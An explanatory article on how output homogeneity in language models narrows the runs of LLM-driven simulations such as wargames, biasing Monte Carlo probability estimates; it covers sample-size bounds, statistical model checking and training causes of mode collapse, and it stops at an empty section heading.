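# Output homogeneity of language models and the undercoverage of trajectories in Monte Carlo simulation

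## How a language-model simulation is used to estimate probabilities

In a language-model simulation, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the part of people, organisations or states. Often another model narrates the results of their actions. Researchers have built such simulations of small-town elections, small businesses and international crises. A model's text varies from one run to the next, so the same opening situation can lead to different endings. A researcher can repeat the simulation many times, count how often each ending occurs, and treat the share of runs that end in war, for example, as the probability of war.

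Output homogeneity casts doubt on that reading. It is the tendency of one model, or of several models, to give similar outputs where many different ones would be acceptable. If the models that play the agents keep making the same few choices, repeated runs cluster on a few courses of events and miss others, including rare and serious ones. Undercoverage means that courses of events possible in the real system are missing from the sample or under-represented in it. How much this distorts a probability estimate depends on how the simulation produces the estimate.

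### One turn of a simulated crisis

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an open-source program that plays wargames in free text. One of the paper's games involves two fictional neighbours in Central Asia, Azuristan and Crimsonia. Azuristan governs the province of Tyriana, but most people there belong to Crimsonia's main ethnic group. Azuristan has ten nuclear weapons and Crimsonia has eight. The game begins when Tyriana declares independence and its local leaders ask Crimsonia to defend them.

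Language models play the president of Azuristan and the premier of Crimsonia. Each receives a prompt containing the record of the game so far, a persona (a description of the character to play) and a question about how it responds. In the published example, both leaders have a "dove" persona, with instructions to avoid war at all costs. The president proposes talks, investment and tax breaks for Tyriana, and more troops along the border. If war looks imminent, he would consider further concessions or even a peaceful division of the country. The premier, who has not seen this plan, backs Tyriana's bid for independence, suggests mediation, keeps the army ready but restrained, and looks for trade agreements with Azuristan.

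Both plans then go to the game master (called "control" in Snow Globe), the language model or program that describes the world to the agents and determines the results of their actions. Its prompt instructs it to combine the plans into one account of the following month and to include unexpected consequences. In the resulting account, the two leaders do roughly what they proposed. Then several Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan, which complicates the talks, other countries threaten sanctions, and ethnic tension flares up elsewhere in both states. The game master added the defections, which neither leader had planned, and whatever it adds goes into the record from which the next move starts. A surprise in such a game is therefore also model output, and the model's tendencies shape it as much as they shape the leaders' plans.

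Snow Globe keeps the state of the world only as text. The game master in Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, enforces stricter constraints on that state. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took the name and idea of a game master from tabletop role-playing games. Their game master keeps the state of the world consistent, tells the agents what they can observe, decides the effects of their actions, and resolves conflicts between simultaneous actions. It also tracks "grounded variables", quantities such as money or votes that the researcher wants to control, and can reject an action that violates them. In the Tyrianan crisis, tracking the number of brigades at the border would prevent a president from sending the same brigade to two places.

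Concordia's formulas make plain where chance enters. An agent's action at step t is a random sample,

aₜ ~ p( · | fᵃ(zₜ) ),

where p is the language model, zₜ is the agent's working memory in the form of text (identity, plans, recent observations), and fᵃ is the function that formats this memory into a prompt. The game master's statement of what happened is a sample too,

eₜ ~ p( · | fᵉ(zₜ), aₜ ),

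with zₜ now standing for the game master's own description of the world. The observations it sends back, and the updates of each agent's memory, come about in the same way. Apart from the parts that a researcher writes as ordinary program code, every link in the chain is a draw from a language model.

### From repeated runs to an estimate

A run is one execution of the simulation from the starting conditions to the end. Its trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and narrated events it produces. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of all the draws in the run, each given what came before it. The simulator distribution, Q, consists of these probabilities for all possible trajectories. Q is specific to one configuration, so using a different model, rewording a persona, changing the sampling temperature or adding a move gives a different Q.

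A property is a yes-or-no condition on a trajectory, such as "armed conflict breaks out within ten moves". The probability of a property φ under the simulator, Q(φ), is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that have it. There are far too many possible texts to compute this sum, so researchers run the simulation n times, count the k runs that have the property, and use k/n as the estimate. This is a Monte Carlo experiment, the standard way to estimate a quantity by repeated random trials.

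Hogan and Brennen ran their simulation with three pairs of leaders: two doves, a dove in Azuristan and a "hawk" in Crimsonia, and two hawks. A hawk is a leader who will accept war for national goals. Each pair got 20 runs of a single move covering one year. Armed conflict broke out in 1, 4 and 14 runs respectively, giving estimated probabilities of 5%, 20% and 70%. Hogan and Brennen caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities and claim only that personalities affect outcomes. They are right to be cautious, because the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide: 0.1% to 25% for the two doves, 6% to 44% for the mixed pair, and 46% to 88% for the two hawks. Two hawks clearly fight more often than two doves, but 20 runs per pair are too few to establish that a single hawk makes a difference.

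### Properties and statistical model checking

Engineers use the same counting procedure on models of hardware, biological systems and computer security, where it is called statistical model checking. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as essentially Monte Carlo simulation, plus a statistical evaluation that turns the sample into a confidence interval. According to *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), the method requires only that the system can be executed and that its runs follow its own probability distribution, so a wargame played by a commercial model with hidden internals qualifies. Every choice in the system must, however, be random, with a definite probability. A Snow Globe game in which a human takes over one of the leaders doesn't meet this requirement, because a person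 who plays as they like has no fixed distribution to sample from.

Statistical model checkers take their properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Let c stand for "the two states are in armed conflict". Then

F≤10 c

means that at some point within the first ten moves the two states are in armed conflict. F stands for "finally". The operator G, "globally", covers every point of the trajectory, and U means "until": (¬c) U s says that no armed conflict occurs until a settlement s, and that the settlement does come. The limit of ten moves has a practical use. A run of ten moves always decides whether F≤10 c is true, whereas a game that has stayed peaceful so far can never refute an open-ended "eventually".

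The symbols are exact, but the game master writes prose, so a reader, human or machine, has to decide whether c holds. Snow Globe lets the game master answer preset questions about the finished game. When an outcome is rare, the reader's mistakes can greatly distort the estimate. If conflict occurs in one run out of 1,000 and the reader wrongly finds it in 1% of the peaceful runs, the estimate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and adding runs will not correct it. Having a language model write the formula is also risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of model translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning.

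Existing tools for checking the traces of language-model agents mostly test whether the agents behave acceptably. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check the log of an agent's tool calls against rules such as G(search → F cite), "after every search the agent must at some point cite", and compute a compliance score without a model as judge. Logged calls are discrete events, so the method does not have to interpret prose. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, come closer to estimating probabilities. They reduce an agent's situation to a few true-or-false features, learn from recorded traces how often one combination leads to another, and intervene when the predicted chance of staying safe drops too low. This cut unsafe behaviour in household tasks by 65%. However, they learned each model from 30 traces, while a formal guarantee within 0.1 would require between 185 and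 about 100,000, depending on the domain and the kind of guarantee. Dantas and colleagues find that such runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing safety, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Yet Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, point out for defence staff work that checking each event separately misses violations that arise only from several steps together.

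*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies statistical model checking to two versions of a simulation, a conventional one with many simple agents and one in which a language model steers one of the agents. The experiment measured the share of "happy" agents over 60 steps. Both versions needed only 20 runs for a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, because results varied little from run to run. The conventional version took about 2 seconds in total, while the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or roughly seven and a half minutes per run.

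### How many runs an estimate needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an estimate misses Q(φ) by a margin ε or more:

Pr( |k/n − Q(φ)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to the risk δ that one is willing to run, solve for n, and the required number of runs is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and dividing ln 40 (about 3.689) by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. Budde and colleagues consider this wasteful and recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact method used for the wargame intervals above, which needs at most 9,701 runs. With either method, halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

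A margin of 0.01 is of little use for a tail event, an outcome of low probability and usually of high consequence. If the true figure is 0.001, the margin is ten times as large as the thing measured. The relative standard error, the typical size of the sampling error as a fraction of the probability itself, suits such events better. For plain Monte Carlo it equals

√( (1 − q) / (nq) ), with q = Q(φ),

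as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) states for samples from language models. For small q this gives the rule in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), n = 1/(qr²) for a relative error r. An event of probability 0.001 and a relative error of 10% thus require about 100,000 runs, in which the event will turn up about a hundred times.

A rare event often does not occur in any run. If an event has probability q, the chance of n runs without it is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so after zero events in n runs the 95% upper limit on q is roughly 3/n. If the two doves had kept the peace in all 20 of their runs, a war probability of nearly 15% would still have been compatible with the result. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 runs without a war.

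| Runs | Error at 95% confidence (Hoeffding) | Upper limit after zero events | Relative standard error at probability 0.001 | Computing time at 446 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 15% | 707% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 0.08 | 1% | 182% | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.025 | 0.1% | 58% | 15 days |
| 18,445 | 0.01 | 0.016% | 23% | 95 days |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.003% | 10% | 516 days |

The times in the last column assume that runs happen one after another at the speed measured in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*. Running them in parallel would reduce the total time without lowering the cost.

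Many tools recompute the confidence interval after each run and stop once it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that such intervals can contain the true value less often than their nominal confidence level implies. They list MultiVeStA, the tool used in the experiment with the happy agents, among those that stop this way by default. Textbook intervals also fail on rare events with large effects. In one of their test cases, a rare path had a very large value, and a 95% interval computed from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time. Most batches of runs did not include the rare path, so their results contained no evidence of it.

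Conventional models can be analysed by an exhaustive search of all states instead of by sampling. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that the rarity of an event does not affect such a search, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. A wargame whose state is free text has too many states to search. The remaining options are to do more runs or to use rare-event sampling methods, which steer runs towards the outcome and correct for the steering.

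### The simulator distribution and the target distribution

All these figures concern Q(φ), the frequency with which the simulation, as configured, produces the outcome. The person who commissioned the study wants P(φ), its probability under the target distribution, which holds the probabilities of trajectories in the real or hypothetical system that the simulation stands for. The total error has two parts:

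k/n − P(φ) = [k/n − Q(φ)] + [Q(φ) − P(φ)].

More runs reduce the sampling error, k/n − Q(φ), but not the difference between simulator and target, Q(φ) − P(φ). Suppose that two peace-minded leaders in a crisis like Tyriana's would end up at war once in 50 cases, while their simulated counterparts do so once in 1,000. A study with 100,000 runs would then estimate the probability of war at about 0.1%, with a relative standard error of 10%, when the true probability is 2%. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate too low by a factor of about twenty.

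The statistics also don't reveal a problem when runs are similar. The formulas assume that runs are independent and that the outcome has the same probability in each. Separate runs of an unchanged configuration satisfy that assumption even if nearly all of them produce much the same events. The runs are similar because Q is narrow, and the interval around k/n is valid for that Q. Experiments are needed to determine whether language-model agents do behave this similarly.

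Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their monitor. Its guarantees bound the estimation error but do not cover a badly chosen description of the agent's states. Vezhnevets and colleagues regard generalizing from Concordia simulations to real life as an open problem, with no agreed standard for when results carry over. They advise researchers to vary the wording and incidental details of their prompts, but add that such checks do not replace a comparison with real people's behaviour in the modelled situation, using data that could not have influenced the model. Hardly any such data exist for a standoff between two nuclear states. The Hoeffding bound, the exact interval and the 3/n limit hold for the simulator distribution but do not limit how far it is from the target distribution.

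## How similar language-model outputs are, and why

Language models can be alike in two ways, which affect a simulation differently. Repetition within one model means that the model gives much the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, which directly narrows the simulator distribution. Similarity between models means that different models give the same answer, so a researcher gains little by replacing one with another. Either can occur without the other. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times it was asked to name a cheese, although other models usually answered cheddar.

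### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much each model repeats itself and how similar different models' answers are. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 in the experiment. One asked for a metaphor about time, another for a motto for a social media page about wealth and success. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times. The sampling temperature was 1.0, which leaves a model's own probabilities unchanged. The top-p setting was 0.9, which limits the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) to the most likely candidates that together hold 90% of the probability.

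Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of answers. Identical texts score 1, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models of the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word. When plotted, the time metaphors from 25 models appeared to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

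Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that comparing a similarity of 0.8 with 0.1 or 0.2 is too weak a test. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a language, a topic and a format, which raise their similarity whether or not the ideas agree. They therefore took the answers that 43 of the models had given in the original experiment and measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They distinguished ideas by automatic clustering in one version and by labels from a language model in another. The similarity exceeded 0.8 in 32% of the different-idea pairs with clustering and 20% with labels.

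Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. Even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8. That is 1.9 times the rate for different ideas under clustering and 3.1 times the rate under labelling. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the within-model measurement on 15 newer models and got an average similarity of 0.805, so they dispute only the interpretation of the original figure.

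For simulations, the analysis of the time metaphors is more informative than the averages. A language model recorded what each of 750 new answers compared time to. A river occurred in 80.5% of them, and 36 other comparisons were much less common. In the answers from the 43 original models, the river reached 90.2%, while weaving, supposedly the second cluster, reached only 3.3%. However, many of the less common comparisons in the new answers came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%, and the effective number of comparisons (how many equally common ones would give the same spread) fell from 6.23 to 1.86. An agent in a simulation normally has to choose one action, so 1.86 is probably the better guide.

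Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a favourable example for the original claim. Neither team established how much people's answers would vary. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that mostly does the same may be reproducing a human habit. Without human answers for comparison, the similarity scores can show that the models' answers vary little, but not that they undercover the range of answers people would give.

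### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's census avoids the problems of embeddings by counting exact matches between single words. Parikh put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, in nearly all cases eight times per model. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers from all models. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. The prompt "Pick a word" allows any English word, but 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

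This agreement persisted when replies were not limited to a single word, with oak still coming first in 95% of them. It was not due to small or unusual models either, since answers from the 87 models from major laboratories were at least as concentrated as those from the whole panel. Replies that differed from the favourite also tended to match one another. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

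In the census, Parikh also compared the models' answers in 20 categories with published lists of examples that American undergraduates gave around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students' first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for people. The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used the first. The students were clearly more concentrated than the models when naming countries. Two thirds of them named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

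Newer models do not reliably give more varied answers. Answers became more conventional over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but several of the latest Claude models gave the common answers less often. Parikh found no clear trend across all six major model lines after separating small models from large ones. The census tests one-word answers and does not test anything as long as a president's plan for a disputed province.

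### Rare outputs and absent outputs

An output is absent if the model gives it a probability of zero, and so lies outside the support of the distribution. It is rare if its probability is small but positive. A Monte Carlo simulation will produce a rare output if the researcher does enough runs, and sooner with rare-event sampling, but it will never produce an absent one. No correction can restore an absent output, because its probability remains zero when multiplied by any weight.

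A language model ordinarily gives every token at least a tiny probability at every step, so in principle it can produce any text. Sampling settings can make some texts impossible. With top-p set to 0.9, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least 90%, which excludes any trajectory that requires a different token at that step.

A finite sample cannot distinguish the two cases. In one of Parikh's tests, the base version of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 answers. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a probability of up to about 1.5%.

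For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 openly available models write 1,130,888 poems in 15 forms on 248 topics, a sample large enough to include rare outputs. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. The figure was 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems, although that collection is much smaller and has a different mix of forms. Every model also used many uncommon rhymes, and each used between 9,817 and 20,077 distinct pairs in total. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy" because they can produce varied material but seldom do.

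This is good evidence that collapsed models can still produce rare outputs, but it is less encouraging for simulation. Each model wrote its poems in response to about 70,000 differently worded prompts, so part of the variety came from the prompts. A Monte Carlo study lacks this source of variety because it repeats one starting situation. Some of the rare outputs are also errors. Qwen models used the non-word "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and OLMo models wrote "donsystem" instead of "don't". A rare run of a wargame may likewise result from an error and not be a plausible rare event.

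Asking models for something unusual can widen the range of answers, but many may still be the same. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked simply for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian.

### How reward training concentrates probability

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Preference training, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from a model of human raters' preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

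Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π₀, which may be the base model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two distributions. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π(y) is the new probability of output y, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each π(y) has to equal the same constant at the maximum. It follows that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for all outputs, and solving for π(y) gives

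π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this result for a finite set of outputs and concludes that KL-regularised training prevents mode collapse. The argument is that an exponential is never zero, so every output the reference model can produce remains possible. However, an output can still become extremely rare. Suppose two outputs are equally likely before training, one earns a reward lower by 1, and β is 0.1. Training makes the lower-reward output e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than the other. It stays in the support, but it would probably never appear in a study of a few thousand runs.

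When two outputs earn the same reward, their exponential factors cancel, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model. A rare good answer therefore stays rare relative to a common one. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.09, an uncommon correct answer 0.01, and wrong answers 0.90 in total. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β again at 0.1, the optimal probabilities are about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.0004, respectively. The common correct answer gains about 90% of the probability that the wrong answers lose, although the uncommon one is just as good.

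GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to a flaw in the objective rather than a failure to optimise it properly. In the 2026 conference version, they show that weak regularisation combined with equal rewards, both common in practice, tends to specify a concentrated target distribution. They also report that a modified objective, designed to cover all the high-reward answers, increased diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules, which supports their claim that the objective contributes to the collapse.

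### Typicality bias

In the derivation so far, equally good outputs keep their old ratios. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain how training could make the ratios more extreme. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. If the raters who supply the preference data share this tendency, they will favour typical answers over equally good unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical an answer is by its log probability under the base model, and write the reward as

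r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

with r_true for the real quality of the answer and α for the strength of the bias. (A further term, which is the same for all answers to a prompt, has no effect on the result.) Inserting this reward into the optimum produces an extra factor exp(α log π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y) to the power α/β. The optimum becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp( r_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β.

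Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among answers of equal quality, relative probabilities depend only on π₀(y)^γ, so this increases the share of the most probable answer and decreases that of the least probable.

Suppose a base model gives three equally good moves for a simulated leader probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so each probability is squared, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The least likely move then occurs once in 46 runs instead of once in 10. With a power of 4, it would occur about once in 1,400.

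Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. This is evidence that raters prefer typical text, although typical answers may also be clearer or better organised, which a correctness rating does not measure.

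The argument that this preference leads to mode collapse is mathematical and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Inserting 0.57 into the formula does not give γ for a real model, because Zhang and colleagues calculated log probability per token and used HelpSteer's rating scale, whereas β belongs to a particular training run with its own reward scale. A power of 2 is therefore an illustration, not a measured value.

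### Collapse from reinforcement learning itself

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning would narrow a model's outputs even without biased raters. A model learns more from the outcomes that it samples more often. Of two equally good outcomes, the one that starts slightly ahead thus gets the larger boost, and its lead grows. In their idealised model, the probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ of two outcomes change according to

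d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where the advantage a is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and nothing moves. Two equally good outcomes drift apart only as long as worse ones remain.

In an experiment on a small grid with four equally good regions, a standard method concentrated most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploring. A version that divided each reward by the frequency of the outcome found all four. This confirms the mechanism in a simple setting, but the proof covers only a learner that chooses directly among outcomes and has no KL penalty. The strength of the effect in a full-sized language model still has to be measured.

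### Which training stage removes the most variety

Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can measure how much diversity is lost at each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The versions belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think was trained mainly on reasoning examples from two teacher models, Instruct was trained on a broader mix of sources, and RL-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Their main measure of diversity was the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table gives changes as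 percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both lines that used it. That makes reward training less likely to be the main cause, at least in these models, because supervised fine-tuning uses neither rewards nor preference pairs. Reinforcement learning alone preserved 93% of the diversity. The reinforcement-learning stage of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty, so it should have been vulnerable to the runaway effect that Sinha and colleagues describe, yet average diversity barely changed. The effect may still be strong on particular tasks, since reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removed 37% of the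 base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems. Rewards may also have reduced diversity indirectly, through teacher models that had themselves been trained with rewards, but the comparison does not test this.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the sharper early drop in Think to its narrow set of teachers. This is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled, because Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model and its data differed in several ways besides the number of sources. They also tested whether the cause was the written reasoning that Think produces before it answers. Suppressing it made the answers worse but hardly ever more varied. Parikh got a different result with 25 commercial and open models that let users turn reasoning off. Without reasoning, 22 of them gave less conventional answers. Reasoning may therefore narrow the choices of some models, even if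 it does not explain the collapse in Olmo.

Some loss of diversity is an improvement, since a model that stops giving wrong answers also gives fewer different ones. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. On questions about contested values, where several answers are legitimate, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

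The loss of variety was mostly in meaning, not wording. In Think's stories, an index of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone reading a batch of simulated crises may therefore notice the different wording and miss that the stories are nearly the same.

Parikh's measurements also suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes outputs more similar. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the panel's most common answer 23% of the time, which rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% after the later stages. Post-training does not always lead to the same degree of repetition, though. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share the same original base, but one gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and the other did so in 7.

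### Preferences already present in base models

Although variety falls during fine-tuning, the favourite answers may originate earlier. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models acquire them in pretraining and that fine-tuning exposes and strengthens them. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which dealt with the five topics tested later or used the comparisons that the model was likely to favour. The trained model still had a clear favourite metaphor for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but its metaphors for hope were more varied.

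Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor about each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison made up between 48% and 92% of the later answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was between 1% and 12%. The model did not pick up food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, but five to seven copies of an implausible time metaphor were enough to teach it that metaphor. These results show that fine-tuning strengthens existing preferences more easily than it instils new ones. They do not support the researchers' stronger conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

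They also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Given only the beginning of a sentence, Llama compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the sentence came after the words "Sure! Happy to help.", as in a chatbot's reply, Llama chose a river 87% of the time. With the same opening, OLMo 3 chose a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 did so 76% of the time. A base model can therefore give varied answers to one prompt and very similar answers to another, so using a base model in a simulation does not guarantee varied runs.

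These findings are compatible with the sharpening formula, in which the power γ can only enlarge preferences that the reference model already has. Parikh's data support this, since the favourites were mostly in place before fine-tuning, which then made them more dominant. Out of about six common answers per category, the base models ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning did not change how often the favourite ranked first, but it raised the favourite's average share of the probability among those answers from 0.44 to 0.58.

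"Serendipity" is harder to explain in this way. The base version of that model never gave it in 199 answers. After fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, even though it occurred in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. The later stages reduced it to 2%.

Fortier and colleagues studied metaphors on five topics and used a single base model for the fine-tuning tests. They did not examine the pretraining texts, so they could only infer where the preferences come from.

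It is even less clear why different models settle on the same answers. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared training data, or training on text written by other models, but did not test either explanation. Fortier and colleagues found that three base models from different developers all tended to compare language to a bridge and doubt to a shadow, which suggests a common source in pretraining. Word frequency alone does not explain the agreement. Parikh calculated that the panel's most common answer would have a share of 12% on average if the observed answers were chosen in proportion to their frequency in written English, whereas its actual share was 63%.

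## How similar outputs narrow the course of a simulation

A model that nearly always answers "oak" when asked for a tree won't necessarily make a simulated president do the same thing in every crisis. Runs of a simulation can diverge at each of its many steps, but they can also converge. The agents may keep choosing the same actions, and the game master may keep ruling the same way. Both then work from a record full of typical events, which makes more typical events likelier to follow. Researchers have compared simulations with human behaviour in several settings, with some measuring single answers, some whole interactions and some final outcomes.

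### Agents that act like an average person

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the term "average persona" for the tendency of simulated agents to respond as a typical member of the population would. They distinguish the mean of the agents' behaviour from its variance because agents can match the human average and still differ too little from one another.

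Wu and colleagues' main illustration is a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. A player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, and one who expects them to pick 33 picks 22. In an earlier experiment that they reproduce, which measured single answers, GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did. GPT-4 made other guesses far less often than people did. A researcher who checked only the most popular guesses would find a good match and miss this difference.

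*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, reports even narrower guesses in the same game. Open Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes each concentrated their guesses on one or two numbers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every sampling temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Human guesses in the original experiment averaged 36.7 and were spread over several levels of reasoning. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, so these figures may not apply to current systems.

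A simulation with too little variety among individuals can get a group's behavior wrong even if it gets the average individual right. Wu and colleagues cite the threshold model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. Suppose that each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If a simulation instead gives every persona the average threshold, about 50, nobody starts and no run produces a riot.

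Some group outcomes can arise without this variety. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households with identical, simple preferences still sort into separate neighbourhoods. Wu and colleagues cite a language-model version with fairly similar agents that produced the same pattern. Similar agents are therefore a greater problem when the outcome depends on a few unusual people, such as the first rioter or an officer who fires without orders.

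Researchers often do not check whether their agents vary enough. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading conferences and highly cited work. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings, and all fourteen checked the mean. Only nine checked the variance. Seven of those nine found less variance than among people, and one of the other two used its variance measure to test the simulation's robustness and did not compare it with real data. None of the 21 claimed to match human variance. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on differences between agents, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both mean and variance. The review covers a small selection, including a study by some of the reviewers, so it cannot give a rate for the whole field.

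### What the game master allows

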